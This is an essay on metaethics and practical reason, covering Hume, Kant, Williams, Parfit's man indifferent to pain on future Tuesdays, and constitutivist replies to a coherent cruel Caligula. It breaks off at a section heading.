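# Whether rational agents can have radically different values, and whether outsiders can judge them

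## What "rational" and "radically different values" mean

Moral philosophers have long disagreed about whether reason can determine what a being should care about or can only help it get what it already wants. Could a being reason without fault and still care about things that most humans find pointless or monstrous? If so, would people who don't share its values have any justification for judging it?

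The usual starting point is the Scottish philosopher David Hume's claim that someone who prefers "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger" does nothing contrary to reason. He made it in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), and he was not recommending the preference. He argued that reason only compares ideas, as in arithmetic, or traces causes and effects. A merchant adds up an account to learn what sum will pay a debt, but the answer matters to him only because he already wants to pay. Hume also held that passions do not represent anything. A belief is false when it misrepresents the world, but anger, like thirst, represents nothing, so it cannot conflict with the truth. He therefore allows only two ways in which a passion can be unreasonable: it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or it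 leads a person to choose means that will not achieve the end. Even then the fault lies in the belief. If a man longs for a fruit and becomes convinced that it tastes bad, he stops longing for it.

Hume's next example, which gets less attention, is that it is equally consistent with reason to choose one's own total ruin to spare a stranger the least uneasiness. So his thesis does not make selfishness more rational than extravagant generosity. He thinks the thesis sounds wrong because some passions, such as benevolence and kindness to children, are so calm that people mistake them for reason.

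Kant, in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), took the opposite view, that the moral law binds every rational being. The rule against lying, he wrote, is "not valid for men alone". He argued that a moral law must hold with absolute necessity, which it could not do if it depended on facts peculiar to human nature. Kant agreed that much practical reasoning only fits means to ends. A physician's instructions for a cure and a poisoner's for a certain death are of equal value in that respect, since each serves its purpose perfectly. He called these hypothetical imperatives, and Hume could accept them almost unchanged. They disagree about categorical imperatives, which tell people what to do regardless of what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* points out that if Kant is right about those, all immoral actions are irrational. The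 same article notes that Kant's proof that the law really binds people rests on the premise that a rational will is autonomous, meaning that it is the author of its own law, and that this seems to fall short of what a determined sceptic would ask for.

### Thin and thick rationality

Part of this dispute is about what "rational" means. In *Rationality*, the opening chapter of *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster adapted the label "thin" from the political philosopher John Rawls for a theory that requires only consistency within a person's beliefs, within his desires, and between both of these and his actions. Thin rationality means having consistent beliefs and preferences and taking effective means to one's ends, whatever they are. Thick rationality also requires responding to what there is reason to care about, so some ends count as irrational in themselves. Many recent philosophers make much the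 same distinction between "structural" and "substantive" rationality.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) adapts an example from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. Jo intends to kill Jay as brutally as she can, and she believes that no weapon would be more brutal than a cleaver. If she still doesn't intend to use a cleaver, her attitudes don't fit together, and she is irrational in the thin sense. Once she decides to use one, she is rational in that sense, even though she wants to kill a man as violently as possible. But if there is reason not to kill Jay, she is still irrational in the thick sense, because she fails to respond to that reason.

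Darwall also used the example to challenge an argument about where reasons come from. Many philosophers of the time thought that all of a person's reasons depend on her desires or ends. Some argued that it is irrational not to take the means to one's ends, so whoever fails to take them ignores a reason, and so ends generate reasons. On that view, Jo gives herself a strong reason to use a cleaver merely by wanting Jay to die violently, and anyone could create reasons for an atrocity by wanting to commit it. Darwall rejected the first inference on the grounds that being coherent and responding to reasons are separate demands. Calling a murderer thinly rational therefore concedes very little, not even that he has a reason to do what he is doing.

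Some philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon and John Broome, would reserve the word "rational" for coherence alone. Broome imagines Lois, who does not know that the fish in front of her contains salmonella. She has a decisive reason not to eat it, yet nobody would call her irrational for doing so. Defenders of the thick notion answer that only the reasons a person's evidence makes available to her should count, in which case Lois is rational. This dispute looks at least half verbal, since those who restrict the word still accept that people ought to do what they have most reason to do. The substantive question is whether any reasons bear on Jo's ends regardless of what Jo wants.

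A final value is something that an agent cares about for its own sake. An agent's values differ radically from those of most humans if its final values conflict with theirs and no added information or better reasoning would bring them into line. The condition about information rules out many apparent cases, such as two relatives who fight over a child's medicine because one of them believes it is poison. The condition about reasoning is ambiguous in the same way as "rational". Jo may never change her values if better reasoning means only more consistency, but perhaps she must if it includes seeing what there is reason to care about. Some philosophers accept the convergence claim, which says that all fully informed and fully rational agents would come to share their basic values. The hardest case for their arguments is a coherent tyrant.

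### What "possible" can mean

People who ask whether such an agent is possible may be asking whether the description is free of contradiction, or whether a human being, with a human brain and upbringing, could actually be like that. They may also be asking whether such a creature is likely to evolve, or whether anyone is likely to build one.

Hume's remark about the finger requires only that preferring the world's destruction to a scratch involve no contradiction. He could have denied that any human being prefers it, since he counts the love of life and kindness to children among the instincts "originally implanted in our natures". Evolution gives us good reason not to expect creatures with this preference, because they would leave no descendants, but that is not evidence that the preference is incoherent.

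Which sense matters depends on the claim. Kant claims that every rational being necessarily has reason to obey the moral law, so a single conceivable being that reasons faultlessly and has no such reason would refute the claim, even if none ever lived. Actual liars don't refute it, however many there are, because Kant says that reason would require sincerity in friendship even if there had never been a sincere friend. Conceivability is almost useless to someone who wants to know what to expect from real strangers, and who needs evidence from psychology, biology or engineering instead.

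A related confusion is to mistake agreement about means for agreement about final values. Kant noticed that parents have their children taught many skills because they cannot know what ends the children will later adopt. Health, knowledge, money and time are also useful for nearly any end. A physician and a poisoner would both like a well-stocked pharmacy, but this instrumental agreement shows almost nothing about whether they share a final value. Wanting the same means may even bring them into conflict if there is only one pharmacy.

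Hume offers a way to tell whether people want the same thing as an end or only as a means. A person who wants something only as a means becomes indifferent to it once he learns that it will not bring about the end. We can therefore ask who would still want the money if it bought nothing. Kant thought that every dependent rational being has happiness as an end by natural necessity. But each wants his own, so two people who both want "my happiness" can want incompatible things.

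### Owen Wingrave and his family

Thick rationality can find fault with Jo only if some reasons apply to people whatever they care about. The philosopher Bernard Williams doubted that any do. *Internal and external reasons*, included in his collection *Moral Luck* (1981), takes its main example from a story by Henry James. All of Owen Wingrave's male ancestors were soldiers, and his family urge him to join the army because family pride requires it. Owen hates everything about military life. His family might still say that there is a reason for him to join, and they would not withdraw the claim if they learned that nothing in Owen would ever lead him to agree.

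Williams distinguishes internal reasons from external ones. An internal reason is one that could move an agent after he deliberates soundly from what he already cares about. An external reason is one that he supposedly has whether or not such deliberation could move him. For Williams, what an agent cares about includes loyalties, emotional reactions, habits of evaluation and long-term projects, none of which need be selfish. An agent can also be wrong about his reasons. A man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he does. Deliberation can also change what a person wants, since someone who vividly imagines where a plan would lead may lose the desire for it or find a new one.

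Williams's argument against external reasons starts from the premise that a reason for acting must be capable of being somebody's reason, and so of explaining what he does. An external reason statement is supposed to be true of Owen even though he has no motive to enlist, so its truth alone could never explain his enlisting. The explanation also needs a psychological state, and the obvious candidate is Owen's new belief that the family tradition is a reason to enlist. But if Owen believes that, he already has a disposition to act on it, and an internal reason statement is true of him. The external claim must therefore differ in how it requires him to acquire the belief. Being swept away by his relatives' rhetoric isn't enough. He has to reach the belief by considering the matter rightly, which means that rational deliberation would bring him to the new motive whatever motives he began with.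 Williams sees no way for that to happen, because Owen can deliberate only from motives he already has, and if those could lead him to the new one, he had an internal reason all along.

The argument is strong against anyone who wants to convict Owen of irrationality, a charge that Williams calls "bluff" once the speaker has given up any appeal to Owen's own motives. It is weaker against someone who says that a consideration can count in favour of an action even if the agent could never reason his way to it, because that person can deny that reasons must be reachable by deliberation. Williams also concedes that there is no fixed boundary between rational thought and "inspiration and conversion". This concession has larger effects than he acknowledges, because it makes it hard to establish that any actual person has no internal reason to do something. He says that people are seldom in a position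 to know this. When a patient persistently denies any interest in his health, for example, others still suspect that at some level he wants to be well. An author who imagines an agent can stipulate that the agent has no such motive.

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998) sets Williams directly against Kant, who held that knowing an act is right already gives someone a reason to do it. Williams was a little more guarded than this contrast suggests, because he did not assume that "there is a reason for him to" means the same as "he ought to". The Wingraves' claim is about family honour and need not be a moral claim at all.

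If external reasons exist, something must make statements about them true. Normative realism is the view that some truths about what matters do not depend on anyone's attitudes. A realist can say that Jo has reason to spare Jay and that Owen has no reason to enlist, whatever Jo or the Wingraves want.

Constructivists hold that truths about an agent's reasons follow from the agent's own evaluative standpoint. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* contrasts this view with realism by updating a question from Plato's *Euthyphro*: realists think people value things because the things are valuable, while constructivists think things have value because people value them. Kantian constructivists believe that every standpoint, if made fully consistent, yields morality. Humean constructivists deny this.

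Moral relativism is the view that moral judgements are true or justified only relative to a moral framework, and that no single framework is correct for everyone. This is a stronger claim than that cultures disagree. It does not by itself imply that anyone must tolerate what another culture does.

### Four ways of judging from outside

People do several things when they judge someone whose values they do not share, and Williams's argument, even if it succeeds completely, applies to only one of them. The Wingrave story has examples of them all. According to the plot summary in Mantex's *Owen Wingrave*, Owen calls war barbaric, and his grandfather and maiden aunt attribute his refusal to cowardice and threaten to disinherit him.

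When Owen calls war barbaric, he is saying that a practice is bad. He needs a standard to say so, but he doesn't have to assume that soldiers have any motive to lay down their arms. Williams accepts that we can sensibly call a man cruel, selfish or inconsiderate, or say that things would be a lot nicer if he were different, without claiming that he has a reason to change.

In Williams's example, Owen's relatives go further and say that he has a reason to enlist. The equivalent claim about a bad practice is that the person engaged in it has a reason to stop. The dispute about internal and external reasons matters here because, if Williams is right, the truth of that claim depends on what the person cares about.

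To accuse someone of cowardice is to blame him, which means holding a failing against him personally. Blame usually presupposes that he could have known better and acted differently. It may also presuppose that he had a reason to act differently, and the American philosopher Gilbert Harman based his notion of an "inner judgement" on this idea.

Threatening to disinherit someone is interference, which raises its own questions about who has the authority to interfere, what it would take, and whether it might do harm. People can interfere without blaming, as when a friend knocks the glass of petrol out of the drinker's hand, and they can blame without interfering, as when they condemn a long-dead emperor. These acts occur separately often enough that an argument for or against one rarely settles the others. Proving that a tyrant has no reason to stop does not show that tyranny is acceptable,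 and showing that a custom is bad does not by itself make a case for sending soldiers to end it.

All four acts call for justification, either to oneself or to others. Jay's friends can justify their condemnation of Jo to themselves, without her agreement, by checking the facts and asking whether they accept the standard on reflection and would apply it to people they like. Justifying it to Jo is harder because they must offer considerations she could take up, and on Williams's account these have to connect with something she already cares about.

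Scanlon's theory of morality centres on the demand for justification to others. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it holds that an act is wrong if it would violate any set of principles for general conduct that "no one could reasonably reject" as a basis for free and informed agreement. Jo will reject every principle that protects Jay, so whether the theory condemns her depends on what "reasonably" means. If her rejection counts as unreasonable because it gives no weight to Jay's life, then the standard is a thick one, and a justification that meets it may not move her. Scanlon's account also starts from a reason to live with others on terms that they could not reasonably reject, and it does not explain what having that reason consists in. If Jo does not care about living with anybody on agreed terms, Jay's friends could fully justify their judgement and still be unable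 to give her a reason she has any motive to heed.

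## A man who does not mind pain on future Tuesdays

Jo wants to kill someone, so people who call her irrational may only be expressing how wicked they think she is. The British philosopher Derek Parfit avoided this complication in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by imagining a man whose odd preference hurts only himself. The man is a hedonist who cares greatly about how pleasant or painful his future experiences will be, except for those on future Tuesdays, to which he is indifferent. When a Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone does. If he has to choose between an agonising operation next Tuesday and a much milder one the next day, he chooses the agonising one.

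Parfit ruled out every mistake that might explain this choice. The man knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt far more and that he will be the one suffering. He knows that Tuesday is only a name in a conventional calendar. He is simply indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, and doesn't think the agony will toughen him, serve as a penance or make him wiser, any of which might make it sensible to choose the worse pain.

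Hume would not call this preference irrational, and at any given moment the man is rational in the thin sense. Parfit still concluded, "Preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational."

### How a desire could be irrational in itself

Parfit thought Hume was wrong to suppose that reasoning deals only with beliefs. People also have reasons for acting, and these are seldom the desires themselves. Someone reads a book because it is witty, or helps a stranger because the stranger needs help. Desires normally get their support from something that makes their objects worth wanting, so a desire can also lack that support. Parfit argued that it is irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting, and more irrational to want something worth avoiding. He used "irrational" broadly to mean open to rational criticism, which is a matter of degree.

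Parfit held that liking or disliking a sensation cannot be irrational, however odd it seems. Some people love cold showers and others hate them, and many can't bear the squeak of chalk but don't mind other squeaks that sound much the same. He even defended a whim to have parsley on the moon, an example he took from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. He thought people are most clearly irrational when they draw an arbitrary line in choosing between pains or pleasures.

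Another of Parfit's imaginary characters cares equally about everything that will happen to him in the next twelve months and half as much about everything later. He would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now, because he counts the three weeks as one and a half. Nobody is like this, but many people care less about a pain the further away it is. In a 1995 interview, Parfit compared this bias with indifference to future Tuesdays. He said that postponing an ordeal won't make it any less painful at the time, "or any less ours".

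Parfit used these examples to support the Critical version of what he called the Present-aim Theory. On this theory, what a person has most reason to do depends on what he wants or values now, not on what would be best for him over his whole life. On the Instrumental version, his reasons depend on his present desires as they are. On the Deliberative version, they depend on what he would want if he knew the relevant facts, thought clearly and was free from distorting influences. Neither version gives grounds for criticising the man who does not mind pain on future Tuesdays, because he already knows the facts and is thinking clearly. The Critical version does, because it holds that some desires are irrational and provide no good reason for acting, while others may be rationally required.

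A defender of the Deliberative version might answer that nobody who thought clearly would be indifferent to future Tuesdays. Parfit had a good reply. If this is true by definition, because "thinking clearly" excludes such desires, then the defender must already have decided which desires are irrational, and has conceded the point. If it is a prediction about people who think clearly, it is hard to check. Even a correct prediction would show only that clear thinkers happen not to have the desire, without explaining what is wrong with it.

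### Street imagines the man in detail

Sharon Street defended the man in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). As a Humean constructivist, she cannot accept that a coherent and well-informed person is mistaken simply because he cares about the wrong things. Richard Chappell describes and criticizes her strategy in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). According to Chappell, she asks what the man would be like in person and distinguishes two cases, depending on how he feels once Tuesday comes.

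Suppose his preferences change at midnight, which is the natural way to read Parfit's description. On Monday he would pay to have the operation on Tuesday. On Tuesday morning he would pay to put it off until Wednesday, and on Wednesday he would pay again to put it off until the following Tuesday. If the surgeon kept agreeing, he could keep paying twice a week forever and never have the operation. Street describes the stages of such a man as at war with each other. On Monday he tries to make sure he can't escape on Tuesday, because he wants to spare himself the lesser pain later in the week, and on Tuesday he does everything he can to undo that plan.

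This is a miserable way to live, but he always does what he most wants at the time. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019), a paper about an imagined artificial general intelligence, points out that economists usually call an agent rational if its preferences are complete, reflexive and transitive and it acts to satisfy them. An agent whose preferences change over time can meet that definition. The paper compares such an agent's past and future selves to two people who disagree, neither of whom need be irrational.

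If the comparison holds, the man on Monday looks like somebody who arranges for another person to be hurt, and the obvious complaint against him is moral. Chappell sets this version of the case aside partly for that reason. But I think Parfit has more to say about it, because he stipulated that the man regards the Tuesday patient and the Wednesday patient as equally himself, so the man cannot excuse his choice by treating one of them as a stranger.

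Now suppose that he is also indifferent to the pain when Tuesday comes. Street calls this character Indy and imagines that some bizarre evolutionary history has given him a regular psychological cycle, one part of which happens to coincide with Tuesdays and leaves him detached from pain. He still feels it, but he stays calm, much as a Buddhist monk might distance himself from the pain of hot coals. The charge of irrationality starts to look weaker, because readers of Parfit's example naturally picture the agony they would feel, whereas Indy will not suffer in the ordinary way. For him, choosing to have the pain on a Tuesday is rather like choosing to have an operation on a day when an anaesthetist is available.

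### Chappell's test

Chappell objects that Indy isn't really indifferent to Tuesdays as such. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that he no longer minded being in pain and infer that it was Tuesday, so his detachment doesn't depend on knowing the date. His preference may therefore reflect a difference in what the pain is like for him, whereas Parfit wanted the date to be the only difference.

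To restore that feature, Chappell describes a man whose psychology does not change in cycles and whose preferences refer to Tuesday under that description. If this man wrongly believes it is Wednesday, pain feels as agonising as on any other day. Chappell then proposes a choice between two sessions on a machine that can produce any experience. In the first, the operators wait until Tuesday and give the man intense suffering, if necessary brainwashing him into thinking it is Wednesday so that he cannot detach himself. In the second, they wait until Wednesday and give him moderate suffering.

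Suppose intense suffering counts as roughly nine and moderate suffering as four. In the hospital, Indy's detachment might reduce the nine to almost nothing, so he suffers less by choosing Tuesday. On the machine his detachment is gone, so Tuesday's suffering stays at nine. Someone who wants to suffer as little as possible should now choose Wednesday, while someone who is truly indifferent to future Tuesdays will still choose Tuesday.

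If Indy chooses Wednesday, he is sane, but he cared about suffering on Tuesdays all along. Street would then have defended a man with an ordinary aim, despite his unusual constitution. If he chooses Tuesday, he has the attitude that Parfit described, but his detachment no longer makes the choice look reasonable. He is choosing to feel the agony in full, and the only reason for doing so is that it falls on a Tuesday.

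Street could object that Chappell's case depends on the deception. His character apparently finds pain less agonising when he knows that it is Tuesday, since otherwise the operators would not need to mislead him. In an ordinary hospital, then, he too might have a sensible motive for booking Tuesday. But this only shows that the test is far-fetched, as Parfit's example already was, and Street would still have to say which session he ought to choose.

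Street's better answer is to let him choose Tuesday and deny that he makes any mistake. Chappell still judges the preference irrational, but he acknowledges that this judgment rests on intuition, and Street could explain the intuition differently. Human beings can hardly help dreading their own agony, so they would find a creature without that dread senseless even if it had made no mistake. This answer is consistent with her view of reasons, but she loses the advantage she gained by describing Indy so sympathetically, because she has to accept that a person can knowingly arrange to suffer horribly, for no purpose, without any failure of reason. Chappell's test therefore succeeds against her attempt to make the preference look sane, but it does not refute her theory of reasons.

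Philosophers who base reasons on desires need not agree with Street. *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* (Shemmer 2020) counts her among those who think that only an agent's current desires are a basic source of reasons. David Sobel, who also bases reasons on desires, disagrees. He proposes that if a person will later have a reason to get something, he has a reason now to help bring it about. Sobel treats disliking a sensation as a kind of desire, so anyone in agony has a reason to want it to stop. On his principle, the man therefore has a reason on Monday to prevent Tuesday's agony, and he should choose Wednesday.

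Shemmer objects that Sobel's defence is circular. Sobel says that following the principle serves the agent's own concerns, but the dispute is about whether future concerns should count now. Shemmer imagines learning that he will one day lose all his intellectual interests and live for money. It is far from obvious that he must start working towards that fortune today. Agony is a more persuasive example than wealth, but people may be persuaded by how bad agony is rather than by a general rule about future desires.

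### What follows if the man is irrational

Even if Parfit and Chappell are right about the man, his fault might lie in a combination of attitudes rather than in any single desire. In *Parfit's Ethics* (2021), Chappell says that there is at least some rational pressure to treat like cases alike. If pain is worth avoiding on other days and feels no different on Tuesdays, the man should want to avoid it then too. A philosopher who bases all reasons on desires can accept this, because although it requires more than ranking one's options consistently, it does not imply that any desire is irrational on its own.

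The man could also remove the arbitrary line by ceasing to care about future agony on any day of the week. Chappell thinks this would only make his error worse. The Tuesday example does not establish that, so Chappell relies on Parfit's claim, in his later book *On What Matters* (2011), that everyone has a reason to want to avoid all future agony. Many people find that claim hard to deny, but Shemmer denies that our intuitions are so uniform. He describes a young mountaineer who jumps between rocks at a cliff's edge without a rope and truly doesn't care that he may end up disabled and in pain. In Shemmer's view, people sometimes treat such future considerations as strong reasons, sometimes as weak ones and sometimes as none, and do not think these differences irrational.

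One can accept Parfit's claim about agony without accepting his whole theory of reasons. Parfit held that the idea of a reason cannot be explained in other terms. In *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, Smith grants that we may well always have a reason to want to avoid agony, but he doubts that reasons are as basic as Parfit supposed. He favours Judith Jarvis Thomson's proposal that a reason to want something is a consideration that supports the thought that it is desirable. On that account, the man could be irrational because he ignores good evidence about which operation is less desirable. The account does not settle what makes anything desirable, and Street and Parfit would disagree about that.

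*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, an online forum post, argues that if the hedonist who does not mind pain on future Tuesdays were fully rational, he would care equally about his pains on every day. It then applies the same reasoning to a mind ten million times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann. But the hedonist already knows that the day makes no difference to how much a pain hurts, so it is unclear what extra intelligence would teach him. Coming to care about other people's pain would be a larger step, since a mind that cared equally about all its own pains might still care nothing for anyone else's.

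Parfit's closest example involving other people is a man who gives generously to victims of fire or flood within a mile of his home and ignores those a quarter of a mile further out. Parfit called this pattern irrational too, but the criticism depends on the man already caring about strangers. Parfit wrote that having no concern for others at all, "though deplorable, may not be irrational". He left open whether reason requires people to care about the needs of others.

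Chappell reconstructs a further argument of his that could help to close the gap. Rational egoists think that each person has most reason to do whatever would make their own life go best. They say that it is irrational to prefer a small benefit now to a much greater one later, but not to prefer a small benefit for oneself to a much greater one for someone else. To explain why timing shouldn't matter, they may say that pain is bad because of how it feels, and that later pain feels just as bad. But another person's pain also feels just as bad. If the explanation justifies concern for one's own future, it seems to justify concern for other people as well.

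An egoist can object that his own future pain will at least be his. Parfit replied that "now" is as special to the moment of choice as "I" is to the person choosing. Someone can ask why he should make a sacrifice now for his later self, just as he can ask why he should make one for a neighbour. This is a problem for egoists because they insist on prudence but reject any requirement of altruism. It is a much weaker objection to Street, who can reject both requirements and say that people have reason to look after their future selves or their neighbours only if something they already care about gives them that reason.

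## A tyrant who values cruelty and makes no mistake in reasoning

Street can say that a man who arranges his own agony for no purpose makes no mistake. Her theory is harder to accept when someone wants other people to suffer. The standard example comes from the American philosopher Allan Gibbard (1999), in *Morality as consistency in living*. Gibbard imagines a version of Caligula, the Roman emperor from AD 37 to 41, whom ancient writers describe as cruel and erratic. The imaginary Caligula aims above all at the suffering of others, knows the relevant facts, and has perfectly consistent aims and plans.

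These conditions exclude most real cruelty. A ruler who tortures rebels as a deterrent wants order, and he would no longer want to torture them if he learned that it provoked more rebellions. Another ruler may believe that his victims deserve their pain or hardly feel it, and somebody could correct him. Gibbard's Caligula holds no such mistaken belief. He tortures prisoners because he wants them to suffer, knows exactly how much they do, and would continue even if he gained nothing else from it.

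He is therefore rational in the thin sense. Philosophers who think reasoning would still change his values have to identify something in reasoning itself that he has overlooked.

### Smith's argument from the meaning of "reason"

Michael Smith thinks that people who talk about reasons already assume that Caligula would change his values if he were fully rational. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith held that what a person has reason to do depends on what he would want himself to do if he were fully rational. For Smith, a fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and he deliberates well, which includes trying to make his desires more unified. Someone might acquire a new basic desire because it makes sense of several others, or lose an old one because nothing else he wants supports it.

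Smith rejects the view described so far, on which two people with different desires could both reason perfectly and end up with different reasons. When two people argue about whether there is reason to help strangers, they think they are giving different answers to one question. If each meant only "reason relative to my desires", they would not be disagreeing. Smith also thinks that a reason can't depend on anything as arbitrary as the desires a person happens to start with. So anyone who claims that there is a reason to do something implies that all fully rational agents would converge on wanting it done in those circumstances. Smith accepts that if they would not converge, there are no such reasons.

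Smith may be right that people assume fully rational agents would agree, but that assumption could be false. Seventeenth-century judges who argued over whether a woman was a witch all assumed that there were witches. Smith therefore needs evidence that fully rational agents would agree, and he points to moral arguments that have ended in wide agreement, such as the argument over slavery. These are some evidence about human beings, who share many concerns before they start to argue, but very little evidence about Caligula, who doesn't share those concerns.

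The demand for unity doesn't obviously help either. Caligula's desires are already more unified than most people's, since nearly everything he does serves a single aim. The demand would count more against a man who tortured prisoners all week and doted on his sister. Smith also argues that a successful criminal who sees no reason to consider his victims is intellectually arrogant, because he sticks to his opinion when almost everybody disagrees with him. But disagreement should worry Caligula only if he and his critics are trying to answer the same question. They may not be, since he can claim that he has reason to torture without claiming that everyone does.

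If Smith is right about the meaning of "reason" and a coherent Caligula is possible, then nobody has any reasons in Smith's sense, not even the prisoners who want to escape. Street would say it makes more sense to drop the assumption that reasons are the same for everyone. Smith later looked for a firmer basis for morality in the nature of agency, a strategy already associated with Christine Korsgaard.

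### Korsgaard's steps from valuing anything to valuing everyone

Korsgaard tries to show that Caligula's own choices commit him to valuing his victims. The argument of Christine Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, lectures at Cambridge that she expanded into a book in 1996, runs roughly as follows when applied to him:

1. Caligula can step back from his impulses. He finds that he wants to torture a prisoner, but once he notices the desire he can ask whether it gives him a reason, and as long as he is reflecting he needs an answer before he can act.
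2. He answers by relying on some description of himself that he values, such as being an emperor or a connoisseur of pain. Korsgaard calls this a practical identity.
3. He could give up any particular identity, but not all of them, because he would then have no reasons and could not act. He needs some identity because he is a reflective being, and this is what Korsgaard means by his humanity.
4. His humanity is therefore the source of all his reasons, so if he takes any of them seriously he must value his own humanity.
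5. Reasons are public, meaning that a consideration which is a reason for one person has force for others as well.
6. He must therefore value humanity in everyone, including his prisoners.

Street attacks the fourth step by asking what it means to say that an agent "must" value his humanity. It could mean that he has a reason to do so that doesn't depend on what he already values. Korsgaard can't rely on such a reason, because as a constructivist she wants to explain reasons without assuming any independent truths about them. Or it could mean that valuing one's humanity is part of being an agent, as having children is part of being a parent. That may be true, but it gives nobody a reason to do anything, just as the definition of a parent doesn't give a childless person a reason to have children. Likewise, a creature that took nothing to be a reason wouldn't be an agent, but it wouldn't be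 disobeying a rule of agency either.

Kantians can reply that some things are necessary means to every end. Caligula must be alive to torture anyone, and even a person who wants to die must live long enough to kill himself. Street accepts that people have reason to take the necessary means to their ends, so perhaps every agent has reason to value whatever acting requires. This may well be enough to defend the fourth step, but it only gives Caligula a reason to protect his own life and power to choose, which he was surely doing already.

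Gibbard's example causes the most trouble for Korsgaard's step from valuing one's own humanity to valuing everyone else's. She acknowledged that her earlier steps show at most that you must "place a value on your own humanity". To go further, she argued that reasons cannot be private, modeling this on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there could be no language only one person could understand. She imagined someone tormenting a stranger, who asks how the tormentor would like it if somebody did that to him. She thinks the tormentor can't hear the question as mere noise and understands it as a reason to stop. He can carry on, but in her view not just as before.

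If asked how he would like to be tortured, Caligula would understand the question and answer that he wouldn't like it. He can also see that his prisoner has every reason to want the pain to end, but because he values cruelty, he takes this as a sign that the torture is working. He can understand the prisoner's reason without sharing it, just as a chess player can see why her opponent wants to save his queen without having a reason to save it herself. Wittgenstein's argument, if it works, shows that Caligula and his prisoner can understand each other, but Korsgaard's conclusion requires them to share an aim.

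### Can an agent deal only with himself?

In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard tried another way of connecting one person's agency to everyone else's humanity. Kenneth Walden reconstructs and criticises her argument in *Morality, Agency, and Other People* (2018). It begins with people who act together. A teacher and a student deciding when to meet each have to treat the other's reasons as bearing on the decision, and in that sense they respect each other. Caligula could avoid this by never deciding anything jointly, or by breaking off as soon as betrayal benefited him. But he can't avoid dealing with himself, because today's plans depend on what he will do tomorrow. He might then resolve to respect only his own humanity. Korsgaard replies that this resolution is ill-formed, because a person creates a self by acting, so before Caligula acts there is no settled "himself" to which he could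 restrict his respect.

Walden answers with an example about settlers building houses on a prairie with no marked plots. If a neighbour suggests that they build a duplex, one settler can sensibly say that he would rather work on just his own house, even though he has only begun it and nobody has decided where it will end. In the same way, Caligula can know well enough where he ends and a prisoner begins.

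Walden also thinks that the conclusion wouldn't follow even if every proposed boundary were faulty. No particular number of hairs separates bald people from the rest, yet a man with 250,000 hairs is definitely not bald. Similarly, the group someone shares his deliberations with can lack a sharp boundary and still definitely exclude somebody.

### "Why should I be an agent?"

The philosopher David Enoch raised a more general objection in 2006. Philosophers call Korsgaard's strategy constitutivism, because it derives norms from whatever constitutes agency. Enoch imagines someone who accepts that an agent must value humanity, or meet whatever other condition the constitutivist proposes, but asks why he should be an agent. He is content to be a "shmagent", who does something very like acting but doesn't meet the condition.

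Luca Ferrero (2009) points out in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* that the norms of chess have force only for people with a good enough reason to play, whereas morality is supposed to bind people whatever they want. Constitutivists reply that people can't decline to be agents as they can decline to play chess. Anyone who asks what reason they have to be an agent is already deliberating about reasons, which only agents do.

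Enoch grants that the shmagent is an agent too, but he denies that being unable to escape an activity gives anyone a reason to care about its standards. Suppose a jailer forces a prisoner to play chess all day. The prisoner can't stop playing, but he may see no reason to try to win. Constitutivists can answer that the prisoner has a life outside the game and can criticise it from there, whereas no one can step outside deliberation and still ask for reasons.

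This answer seems right about any norm that nobody could deliberate without. But it does little against Caligula, because he deliberates extremely well. He weighs options, takes the necessary means and carries out his plans. If those are the conditions of agency, he meets them and remains cruel. Constitutivists could add respect for other people to these conditions, but then they would have to explain why a man who runs an empire and chooses his victims carefully isn't an agent.

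### Walden's attempt to bring in other people

Walden tries to give that explanation. He thinks Korsgaard's argument fails because she starts with an agent who could exist alone, and he argues that agency requires other people from the start.

An agent has beliefs, desires and intentions about particular things in the world. Walden imagines Nigel, who wants to blow up Windsor Castle. His travel guide has confused the castle with Buckingham Palace, so all his preparations concern the palace. Walden thinks that Nigel hasn't formed an intention about the castle, even if it seems to Nigel that he has. An intention must be about one building rather than another partly because of facts that other people could observe, and somebody can identify the intention from these facts only by trying to make sense of the person as a whole. So nobody can be an agent unless a well-informed interpreter could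 make sense of him.

Walden argues that people who reflect on their actions have to consider this condition, just as a sensible shopper considers whether she has any money. He compares interpretation to a game of make-believe. Whether someone is pretending to dig a grave or excavate a pharaoh's tomb depends on what the other players would accept if they had seen enough and set aside their quirks. A player therefore has to recognise the others' standing to tell him that he is making no sense, as a batter has to recognise the umpire's standing to call him out.

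This still falls well short of establishing morality, as Walden shows with a mugger who beats a man called Felix with a pistol and demands his money. Felix understands what is happening. Walden replies that Felix interprets people with his general ability to reason, not a separate faculty, and that his judgements about what makes sense depend on his judgements about what is good, fair or wrong. The mugger can't consistently respect Felix's reasoning about whether an action is intelligible while ignoring his judgement that it wrongs him.

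The last step is the hardest to accept, because people often recognise someone's authority on one question but not on another, even though that person uses the same intelligence for both. A batter can accept an umpire's call without taking the umpire's advice about marriage. Caligula could agree that his prisoners are entitled to say whether his behaviour makes sense, and they would have to admit that it does. Walden also concludes only that Felix's objections must count for something in the mugger's deliberation, and leaves open whether other reasons could outweigh them. Caligula might therefore give his prisoners' objections their due weight and still torture them.

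Korsgaard's successors are still working on the problem that other people pose for her view. Samuel (2023), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, also proposes a social conception of agency, on the grounds that an individualistic one cannot account for the social side of morality. Samuel recognises that a social conception doesn't by itself explain how to derive determinate requirements from agency.

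### Street accepts that Caligula has reason to torture

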